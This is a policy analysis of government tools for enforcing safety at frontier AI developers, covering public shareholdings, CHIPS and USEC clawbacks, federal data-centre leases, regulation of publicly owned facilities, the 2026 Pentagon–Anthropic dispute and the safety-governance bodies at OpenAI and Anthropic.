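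The Constitution also requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning land, among the states by population, which would be impractical here. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI "activity", and Congress does not have to divide excises this way, but a court would consider how the tax works as well as its name.

No court has ruled on a federal tax quite like this one. The government would have a reasonable case, but a tax that takes half of each company in voting stock, and applies to only a few companies, would test the limits of the taxing power. OpenAI's donation would largely avoid this problem, as long as the company really was free to refuse.

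### Sharing the wealth without votes

The government could share the gains from AI without seeking control by holding non-voting shares, putting AI stocks into personal investment accounts, or taxing AI companies and distributing the money. Economists often treat these policies as answers to inequality and job losses. For example, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers the taxation and ownership of capital alongside support for laid-off workers.

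Non-voting shares would remove the worry about government directors but not the conflict over dividends. In the example above, a delay would cost the public $35 billion whether or not the fund's shares carried votes. With non-voting shares, the government would have a financial reason to want a quick release but no power as a shareholder to prevent one.

A diversified fund would reduce the conflict. If AI companies made up only a tenth of a $7 trillion fund, a 10% fall in their value would cut the annual payout by $3.5 billion, or about $10 per American. Relying on taxes instead would not remove the conflict entirely, because the government collects more when companies sell more. It already takes 21% of corporate profits, so it has some interest in AI companies' success whatever happens to these proposals. A share price can fall on the day a company announces a delay, whereas tax revenue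 responds more slowly, and officials may find it harder to connect a change in revenue with one decision.

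## Safety conditions on grants, loans and public land

A government can attach safety conditions to money or land without owning any part of the company. In the agreement, the company makes a promise, for example that outside experts will test every new model before release. The agreement also sets dated milestones and requires regular reports so that the agency can check progress. A company that breaks its promise is in default. Many agreements then allow a cure period, a fixed time to fix the breach, before the agency can withhold payments, end the agreement or use a clawback to recover money it has already paid.

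Holding back a payment is easier than recovering one, because the company may have spent the money. NIST, whose staff run the government's chip subsidies, lists withholding and suspending payments first among its remedies.

In 2024 Bullock and colleagues judged that the government was reasonably likely to use funding conditions to help oversee frontier AI. The government has little experience of this so far, so the best evidence comes from chip factories and a uranium company.

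### What the chip makers promised

Under the CHIPS Act, the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies by July 2026. The U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* provision requires the department to set target dates for each major award and to recover the money progressively if a project runs late. The department can waive the recovery when the company could not have foreseen or controlled the delay, but it must tell Congress within 15 days. The table shows the main conditions.

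| Condition | How long it lasts | What the government can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the project by an agreed date | Until completion | Up to the full award |
| Do not materially expand chip production in China or another "country of concern", with exceptions for older types of chip | Ten years from the award | Up to the full award |
| Do not share sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations through joint research or licensing | The term of the award | Up to the full award |
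| Share profits above an agreed level | At Intel, up to nine financial years | At Intel, up to 75% of the project's subsidy |

The limits on China are the closest to a safety condition, because they restrict what a company does with its technology outside the government-funded project. eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* applies the ten-year limit to the recipient and its corporate group. A contract with a frontier developer would also need to cover its subsidiaries, as would a golden share, for the same reason.

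The rule also gives the government early warning. According to the Federal Register's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), a company must notify the Commerce Secretary before any significant expansion in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. An AI developer could likewise be required to give notice before a very large training run. The rule limits joint research only on technologies the Secretary has named in advance. This is fair to companies but would be harder to do for AI, because developers often discover a model's dangerous abilities only after training it.

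The ban on spending CHIPS money on share buybacks, which Intel still has to follow, is weaker because a company can spend the grant on a factory it would have built anyway and use the money it saves to buy back shares. A grant restricted to safety research would have the same problem unless the developer also promised to keep up its own safety spending.

Profit sharing was common at first. Commerce negotiated it for 27 of the first 40 projects, according to GAO, mainly to avoid overpaying companies that did better than they had forecast. Tech Monitor describes Intel's original version, which had the limits shown in the table. Profit sharing would do little for safety, since the government would collect more when a model sold well.

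### Has the government taken any money back?

GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes three kinds of date for each chip project. Companies can miss an "anticipated" date without penalty. If they miss a due date, they lose the payment for that milestone. Commerce can demand the return of earlier payments only if they miss the clawback date for the whole project.

By April 2026, eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all of them by the due date and about half by the anticipated date. Commerce had paid out only 42% of the money, so it could still withhold the rest. This suggests that companies keep their promises when payment depends on it. But chip makers generally want to finish their factories, whereas a developer may see a safety test purely as a delay.

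Commerce has also changed the terms of its awards. It gave one company two more years to finish two projects, and moved the clawback dates too, because the company wanted to add a third project that it could open sooner. It removed profit sharing from two projects and revised it for another. After converting Intel's award into shares, it treated all six of Intel's projects as complete and stopped requiring reports on the old milestones.

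No company is publicly known to have repaid a CHIPS manufacturing award for breaking a condition. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced as of July 2026. Many projects are still young and most deadlines have not yet passed, so this is weak evidence that Commerce would never claw back an award.

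The government recovered money from Natcast, the non-profit chosen to run a $7.4 billion semiconductor research centre. In August 2025 the Commerce Department declared the award void, arguing that the government had created Natcast unlawfully. It reclaimed most of what it had paid, although $64.1 million had already gone to outside parties for costs such as leases. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed the following month. Natcast had not broken a safety or performance condition, but the case shows that an agency can recover money quickly when it wants to. However, Natcast depended on that money, unlike a large frontier developer.

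### USEC and the rights that the government kept in reserve

The United States Enrichment Corporation, or USEC, made fuel for nuclear reactors. The government privatised it in 1998. In an agreement with the Department of Energy (2002), USEC promised to build a new enrichment plant using centrifuge technology that the department had developed. The agreement set milestones from December 2002 onwards, and the plant was due to reach its first full capacity in March 2010 if USEC built it in Ohio, or a year later if it chose Kentucky.

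If USEC missed a milestone, it could explain why. The department then had 60 days to decide whether the delay threatened the plant's opening and whether USEC was at fault. USEC had 30 days to appeal to the Energy Secretary, and could go to court after that. If the delay was USEC's fault, the department could end the agreement, take back the site and charge USEC for certain costs. It could also require the company to hand over exclusive, royalty-free rights to its centrifuge technology for uranium enrichment, along with the technical data needed to use it.

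This is much stronger than a march-in right, because USEC also had to supply the know-how. A contract with a frontier developer could require it to surrender model weights in the same way, but, as with data rights, the developer could keep using its own copy.

The agreement's terms were more lenient for USEC's existing plant in Paducah, Kentucky. If output fell below the required level for a year, USEC had the next year to correct it before losing its exclusive right to lease the government's enrichment plants. A year to correct a problem may suit a uranium plant, but it would be far too long for an AI developer.

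USEC met eleven of the fifteen milestones for the new plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Milestones moved for American Centrifuge Plant*. The other four concerned financing and operation, and the Department of Energy agreed to modify them while USEC looked for money. In August 2009 the department postponed its final review of USEC's loan guarantee application until the company met further technical and financial milestones (Department of Energy, 2009). USEC never received the guarantee, but the DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department put about $397 million into a centrifuge research programme at the company between 2012 and 2015.

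USEC went through bankruptcy in 2014 and became Centrus. In its report for the quarter to June 2026, Centrus said that both sides' rights over missed milestones "continue to be preserved" and that the time limits for responding to missed milestones remained suspended. The department therefore still has the rights it negotiated more than twenty years ago, but has apparently never used them. In July 2026 the department signed a $900 million contract with Centrus.

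The department probably held back because it wanted a working American centrifuge plant, and seizing the technology could have ended the project. The agreement also became more lenient once USEC had secured its financing and started construction. After that, the department could use these remedies only if USEC was grossly negligent or abandoned the project. A government that relied on a developer's models for defence would have a similar reason to overlook a missed safety test.

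The department's later contracts depend less on punishing failure. Under a 2012 contract with USEC, it bought equipment for the project and would transfer ownership only when the plant reached its promised capacity or secured its financing. The 2026 contract pays Centrus as it meets milestones, with roughly 30% of the money held until the initial phase is complete in 2031. Centrus gains ownership of the new equipment only after meeting its obligations. Payment on completion lets officials protect the public by withholding money, whereas under a clawback the company keeps the money unless officials act to recover it. A government could use the same method for AI by renting publicly owned computers to a developer and extending the rental each time the developer passed an outside test.

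### The data centres on federal land

On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which required the defence and energy departments each to look for at least three sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. Developers had to pay market rent and all construction costs, so the leases were not a subsidy. The main benefits were suitable land and faster permits.

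The full text, in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the departments to include several safety and security terms in the leases, as far as the law and the national interest allowed:

- **Security.** The developer had to follow government standards for protecting the site and its contents, including model weights.
- **Evaluation.** The data centre's owner or operator had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it study and test models for serious risks.
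- **Investors.** The developer had to report who was financing the work, and exclude anyone the departments considered a security risk.
- **Repeated assessment.** The developer had to work with the government on regular assessments of what its models meant for national security.

The evaluation term covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, including models trained elsewhere. It was much broader than a patent right and would have applied before release. But the order did not set a passing grade or give the government power to stop a model that did badly. It also called for developers to give the government access to their models for national security work, so safety was only one of its aims.

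President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, after about six months, too soon to show how the terms would have worked. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318 (Federal Register, 2025), calls for financial support for data centres, possibly including loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify solely because its owner has committed at least $500 million to it.

That month the Energy Department also named four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The Kentucky site is Paducah, where USEC used to enrich uranium. In its announcements, the department stressed financing, power supply and permits. The new order does not require the leases to include model testing or security for model weights, although an agency could still negotiate for them. If Biden's terms had been in a signed lease, revoking his order would not by itself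 have cancelled them. Both sides would have had to agree to the change, as Intel and the Commerce Department did.

### Loans, guarantees and tax credits

In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI proposed extending the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, the companies that make their servers, and electrical equipment for the grid. The credit refunds 35% of a company's investment, but only for projects that begin construction before the end of 2026.

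The following month OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for AI chips. With a guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. After criticism, Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

Some government support reaches AI companies indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. A loan agreement like this binds only the borrower, so the government could not use it to make Microsoft test its models unless Microsoft signed a separate agreement.

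Tax credits usually come with fewer conditions than grants, because any company that meets the legal definition can claim one without negotiating. But Congress can require companies to repay a credit if they later break certain rules. For example, a company that claims the chip credit and then greatly expands production in China within ten years may have to repay it. If Congress ever extended the credit to data centres, it could add a similar rule for developers that skipped safety tests.

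### When a clawback deters

A clawback gives a company a financial reason to keep its promise only if

**p × S > G**

where *p* is the chance that the government will enforce the clawback, *S* is the sum the company would have to repay, and *G* is what it would gain by breaking the promise. The government has to notice the breach and then choose to act, so *p* is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of enforcement after detection.

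Suppose a developer receives a $2 billion grant and promises to have outsiders test each new model before release. The tests take three months, and skipping them for the next model would earn the developer an extra $1 billion. If there is an 80% chance that the government would find out and a 25% chance that it would then demand the grant back, the developer has a 20% chance of having to repay it. That is an average loss of $400 million against a gain of $1 billion, so the developer has a clear incentive to skip the tests.

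To deter a breach, the government would have to be more than 62.5% likely to act on one it had found. If it recovered only a quarter of the grant, as it might under a progressive clawback, the developer would lose $500 million and still come out ahead, even if enforcement were certain. The contract could demand more than the original grant, but US courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that are meant to punish. Congress might have to set a fine by law instead.

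The grant also has to be worth accepting. If testing delayed three models at a cost of $1 billion each, a developer that meant to keep its promise would lose $3 billion to gain $2 billion, so it would turn the grant down. A developer that accepted anyway might be counting on the government not to enforce the terms.

These figures are invented, but real spending makes the problem look worse. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* reported in October 2026 that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending that year. A $2 billion grant would be about 1% of that. Even the $39 billion that Congress set aside for chip factories would cover less than a fifth of Alphabet's planned spending. A grant could still matter to a university spin-off or a small company that makes safety tools.

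A tax credit could be large enough to influence whether a developer meets safety conditions. If Congress extended the 35% credit to data centres and half of Alphabet's planned spending qualified, the credit would be worth about $36 billion for that year. A 20% chance of having to repay it would cost Alphabet $7.2 billion on average, far more than the $1 billion gain in the example. But the credit would be a very expensive way to get safety tests, which Congress could require by law.

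The formula leaves out company concerns such as reputation and the chance of winning later contracts, which could make a modest clawback more effective. But each time a government waives a milestone, other companies learn that the next one may be negotiable too.

### Would land, permits or power work better?

A developer with plenty of cash may still struggle to find a site with enough electricity. If losing a federal site would set the company back two years and cost it $5 billion, a 20% chance of losing it would offset the $1 billion gain from skipping the tests. At any higher chance, keeping the promise would be the better choice. The developer would also be more likely to accept safety terms, because it could not easily buy a substitute.

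The government's bargaining power is greatest before construction. Once a company has installed billions of dollars' worth of chips, closing the site would waste them, eliminate jobs and perhaps interrupt services that the government itself uses. Officials would be reluctant to close a site because a safety report was late, and the developer would know it. A lease could reduce the problem by making land and power available in stages, each depending on recent test results. The agency would then only have to refuse an expansion, which is easier than shutting down a working data centre.

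Safety conditions on federal land would not bind every developer, because companies can build on private land or abroad. A strict federal lease might attract only developers that already planned to follow its safety terms. Federal power over permits is broader, but in the United States, states, local governments and grid operators make many of the decisions about permits and grid connections. The federal government can also generally refuse a permit only for a reason that the relevant law allows. A law on water pollution, for instance, would not normally let officials demand tests of an AI model.

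### What the government may not demand in return

The Constitution also limits these conditions. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even if it could have refused them the benefit. Without this rule, it could use grants and permits to get around constitutional limits on what it can order directly.

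In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they received federal money to fight HIV abroad. The Court struck the condition down for American groups. It held that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not use the money to control the groups' speech outside the programme.

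Most safety conditions should survive this test, because a promise to protect weights or give outside experts access to a model mainly concerns conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Court upheld a law that cut federal funding to universities that excluded military recruiters, reasoning that Congress could have directly ordered the universities to admit them. If Congress can require developers to test their models, it can probably make testing a condition of a grant, even for models that the grant did not pay for.

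Conditions on what a model says would be more vulnerable to free speech challenges. The government can specify how a chatbot it buys for its own offices should answer political questions. Its legal position would be much weaker if it gave a developer a grant for data centres and demanded the same answers from the version sold to the public. Courts have not settled how far free speech rights protect a model's output, but a developer could plausibly claim protection for its own choices about what the model should say.

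Under a separate line of cases on property rights, when a government demands property or money in return for a permit to build on private land, the demand must be related to the harm the building would cause and roughly proportional to it. Requiring a data centre to pay for the extra strain it puts on local roads could meet this standard. Demanding 5% of the developer's shares, or a golden share over all its models, would be much harder to defend. The government has more freedom when it leases its own land, because it is acting partly as a landlord, but it still may not use the lease to punish a company for its political views.

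## Whether a government that owns shares enforces safety more or less

A government that owns part of an AI developer might care more about safety than private shareholders do, because it answers to everyone a dangerous model could harm. The same government might also go easy on the developer, because strict enforcement would lower the value of its shares.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is deciding whether to delay a model for more tests. The delay would cost it $2 billion. Without the tests, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that causes $500 billion of damage. The shareholders can lose at most the company's $100 billion, so their expected loss from a disaster is $1 billion, and they do better by releasing the model without the delay. The public's expected loss is $5 billion, so an owner that counted all of the public's losses would vote for the delay.

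But a government should count the victims' losses whether or not it owns shares. Buying 10% of the developer gives it votes that may help it act for the public, but no new reason to care about the victims. It also gives the government a reason to dislike the delay, which would cut the value of its holding by about $200 million. The safety case for ownership therefore depends on the shares giving the government real power over the developer, unlike the US government's passive shares in Intel.

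The conflict is also stronger for some remedies than for others. A $1 billion fine would cost the government about $100 million as a shareholder, but the Treasury would collect the full $1 billion. Delaying a release would bring in no money to offset any loss on the shares. A government that owns shares is therefore likely to be more reluctant to delay a model than to fine its developer, although the delay may do more for safety.

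### Public power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The best statistical evidence on governments as both owners and regulators comes from American pollution and drinking water rules. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, start from the idea that a regulated organisation complies when compliance costs less than the likely consequences of a violation. A public agency often needs political approval to raise money for new equipment, while a private firm can more easily pass the cost on to customers. Penalties also threaten the agency less, because it faces less competition and has political allies who may get them reversed.

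Regulators also have less reason to punish a public agency. The public they serve would pay any fine, and nobody would believe a threat to close a town's only water supply. Regulators may depend on the agency's services or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants.

Konisky and Teodoro tested this on two laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these. The comparisons adjust for factors including state, year, earlier violations, and local poverty and income. In the table, a statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce.

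| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any Clean Air Act rule during a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Being a "high-priority violator" under that Act | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water: health violations | About 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water: failures to test or report properly | About 29% more | Yes |
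| Receiving any sanction for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Receiving a financial penalty for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Facing formal enforcement for a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. Just over 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, not only power plants and hospitals, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. They argue that the enforcement gaps are real even where they are not statistically significant, because the data cover nearly every facility. That argument is reasonable for describing those years but weaker for predicting what regulators would do elsewhere.

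Wallsten and Kosec's 2008 study of water systems concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance, but Konisky and Teodoro read its detailed results as broadly consistent with their own. Konisky also warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the research, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

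The 29% gap in testing and reporting may be the most relevant result for AI. Water can become contaminated for reasons outside a utility's control, but the utility's managers decide whether to take samples on time and tell the public what they find. Frontier developers make similar decisions about testing their models and reporting incidents.

Holding a minority stake in a developer would be very different from owning a municipal waterworks. Governments, mostly local ones, owned most of the public facilities outright. Only 61 of the water utilities were public-private partnerships, the nearest equivalent to a company that a government partly owns. A developer with a 10% government stake could still raise money from private investors, so it would not need political approval to pay for safety tests.

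The findings on enforcement are more relevant, because officials can depend on a company's products without owning all of it, and perhaps without owning any of it. The Energy Department never used its strongest rights against USEC, probably because it wanted the company's uranium plant to succeed. And a federal agency that regulated a developer would belong to the same government as the shareholder, whereas federal and state regulators have little financial interest in a town's power plant.

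### Nuclear reactors and coal mines

Supporters of private ownership sometimes cite nuclear power. After US states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare changes in several safety measures at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same period. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors generated more electricity.

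In the United States, the term "public utilities" includes private companies whose prices the government regulates, and most of the sellers in the study were of this kind. The sales therefore changed how owners earned money more than they moved reactors from public to private ownership. A regulated utility could generally recover its costs from customers. An independent producer lost sales whenever a reactor shut down, so it had a strong reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns.

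For AI, this suggests that the pursuit of profit improves safety when an unsafe product stops earning money. A developer whose chatbot keeps failing will lose customers. But a model that is very good at helping people break into computers may keep selling well, so its developer would lack the independent producers' incentive to make it safe. The study provides no evidence on whether a government shareholder would create such an incentive.

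Chinese coal mines allow a more direct comparison between state and private owners, and the state-owned mines appear safer. Over 6,000 miners were killed in 2003, according to official figures. A witness at a 2004 hearing (U.S. Congress, 2005) said the Chinese government had some control over safety in large state-owned mines but almost none in small private ones, where most fatal accidents happened.

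The numbers are unreliable, however. The hearing also included an expert's estimate of 12 deaths per million tons of coal. At that rate, 6,000 deaths would mean China had mined 500 million tons, but it mined more than three times as much. Either the official count missed many deaths or the estimate was too high.

The large mines may also have been safer because of their size. A large mine can afford better ventilation and machinery, and inspectors can reach it more easily than thousands of small pits. *Regulating Death at Coalmines* follows long-term death rates at different types of mine and describes how the government overhauled its safety regulation. Wang sees the result as a "new regulatory state" that works through standards, monitoring and enforcement. The mines are therefore weak evidence that owning shares improves safety, since the government responded to the deaths by improving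 regulation.

Mining is also a distant comparison for AI. A mine explosion is obvious and usually kills the owner's workers, whereas a dangerous model may harm people with no connection to its developer, and people may never trace the harm back to the model.

The American records are the best evidence in this research, and they suggest that a government is somewhat more lenient toward what it owns. The effect looks modest, and good regulation might outweigh it. None of the research covers minority stakes or software.

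### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The US government owns no shares in Anthropic, but how it has used its other leverage over the company is some evidence of what it would want as an owner. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of their 2026 dispute and relies mostly on facts that neither side contested.

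American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

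On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon formally applied the label on 3 March, under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers who might sabotage or subvert its systems.

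Anthropic said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about ordinary Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the government should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, wrote that it might disable or alter its model during a war. He later said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception to its rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar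 grounds. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses.

The courts have split. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, without first giving it a chance to respond. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. On 4 March, the day after the formal label, Michael had written to Amodei in an email about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here."

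Anthropic had to challenge the label under the other law in a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the label because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation.

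On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

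The judges disagreed about the government's motives and powers, but nobody disputes that it asked Anthropic to remove two limits that the company considered necessary for safety. It used its position as a customer to press for this. The Pentagon may well be right that elected governments, not companies, should settle such questions. But it used its leverage to seek freedom of action for the military, and a government with votes or directors at Anthropic could have used them for the same purpose. The march-in threat against Harvard's patents likewise came during a much wider dispute.

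The government also still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, while one of the labels remained in force, senior White House officials and Amodei discussed how they might work together on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to use it. A government that owned shares in a developer and wanted its product this much might be slow to hold it back.

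### Delaying a release without owning shares

The same administration showed more interest in caution when models threatened the country's own computers. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that can find and exploit flaws in software. The order relies on classified benchmarks that the NSA administers, and the NSA's director decides which models the order covers (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding takes this to mean public release, while Pillsbury takes it to mean release to other trusted partners, which could come earlier.

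Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rejects any mandatory system of licences or advance approval, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed signing a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The White House also denied overseeing AI models and said that doing so would harm free speech and innovation. The government therefore wanted a chance to find and fix vulnerabilities without taking responsibility for deciding which models were safe to release.

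The US government could still restrict releases. The White House asked for GPT-5.6 to be limited at first, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. Export controls restrict sending technology abroad and, in some cases, sharing it with foreigners inside the United States, so they can narrow a release without banning it at home.

OpenAI may have agreed to the White House's request because it shared the concern about cyberattacks, or because it wanted good relations with an administration that buys its products and had recently blacklisted a competitor. A shareholder with 5% of the votes would have had much less influence than a customer that can also blacklist companies.

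Informal pressure has weaknesses as a safety measure. It may fail with a developer that has little to gain from the government's goodwill, and officials do not have to explain what would make them end a delay. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials are holding back a dangerous model, protecting a favoured competitor or bargaining over something else. Export controls have a firmer legal basis, but they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous inside the United States.

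### Would a stake have changed the dispute?

If the government had owned 10% of Anthropic on the same terms as its Intel shares, it could not have used its stake to remove the company's two limits, and Hegseth would still have had to make the same threats. A golden share with a veto over releases would have let him make a stronger threat, because Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's business but not without releasing new models.

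Ownership might also have partly protected Anthropic. The company says the label cost it billions of dollars in business. With a 10% stake, the government would have lost $100 million for every $1 billion that the dispute took off the company's value, so the Treasury might have objected. However, a government that hesitates to hurt its own investment would also hesitate to penalize the company when it deserved a penalty.

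### The case for an independent holder

Supporters of public ownership can reply that these problems come from giving the shares to whichever administration is in office. Congress could instead give them to an independent body with a fixed mandate, such as reducing the risk of large-scale harm. Its members would serve long terms, and neither the President nor the Pentagon could tell them how to vote. In Anthropic's case, such a body might have supported the company's limits, or decided that military policy was outside its mandate. The commission in the Sanders bill is a partial example, though it would have to balance safety against four other goals.

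This would also reduce the financial conflict, as long as the body's budget and its members' pay did not depend on the share price. The body could accept a delay that lowered the value of the shares without having to defend a smaller public dividend at the next election.

But the President would keep every other form of leverage. Officials acted against Anthropic as customers and guardians of national security, not as shareholders, so an independent holder of the shares could not have stopped them. Kahan and Rock, who studied the companies rescued after 2008, also doubted that a trust or separate management company would do much to keep politics out. A future Congress could rewrite the holder's mandate, although that would be harder than for a cabinet secretary to apply pressure by telephone.

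Independence can also make a public body harder to regulate. Konisky and Teodoro describe how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, resisted environmental laws to build the Tellico Dam. After losing a series of disputes with regulators and in the courts, it obtained an exemption from Congress. A private company with the same losses might have had less support in Congress.

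Cases like this led political scientists James Wilson and Patricia Rachal to suggest in 1977 that people who want more regulation may do better to leave daily management to the private sector. They were writing about enterprises that the government runs itself. A government with a small stake in a developer would not manage it and would have less to defend, so their warning applies mainly to plans for the public to own at least half of a company.

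## How a safety right would have to be written to be usable

Two frontier developers have already given outside bodies some power over their safety decisions. At OpenAI, two state governments helped to set the terms.

### OpenAI's terms with Delaware and California

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected. In October 2025 both agreed not to, in return for commitments from OpenAI. Those commitments are a kind of retained right that the states obtained by giving approval instead of money.

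The main safety power lets the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board halt a release. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can also require milder safety measures. A contract between the foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors receive.

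On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who voted to postpone a profitable model would therefore not have to weigh the lost revenue against the danger.

The states have much less power than the committee. California's officials can meet senior company staff every quarter and some of the foundation's directors twice a year. They receive the committee's contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The foundation must also give them 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a headquarters outside California. They can hire experts to review these changes at the foundation's expense, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Delaware gets advance notice of significant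 governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

California's memorandum does not expressly give the state a right to see test results or to be warned before OpenAI releases a dangerous model. The states are therefore better able to protect the committee's powers than to judge how well it uses them.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times. He said OpenAI had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocacy groups that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony but notes that the dates and reasons are not public. The committee is not known to have cancelled a release. Even so, Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence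 that a safety body can slow a frontier developer.

The same review describes how the committee could miss a problem. On 27 June 2026, during the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that it need not stop. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time, and the review found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. In September, Kolter was still the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board.

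### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust appoints most of Anthropic's directors through a single special share. The share earns no profits and carries no vote on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust has five trustee seats, four of them filled in October, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

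Anthropic's trust has no direct power to stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust's influence comes mainly from choosing directors, and that the IPO filing denies it authority over daily management or strategy. To delay a model against management's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive.

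An empty seat can weaken even this indirect power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of its board, but one of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October, so its directors held three of the six filled seats and the chief executive could break a tie. Founders and employees acting together can also overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that regards the trust as a body more for good governance than for AI safety.

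There is no public account of the trust or its directors stopping a release. They may still have influence, because a company may change its plans to avoid a dispute with its board.

### A model clause

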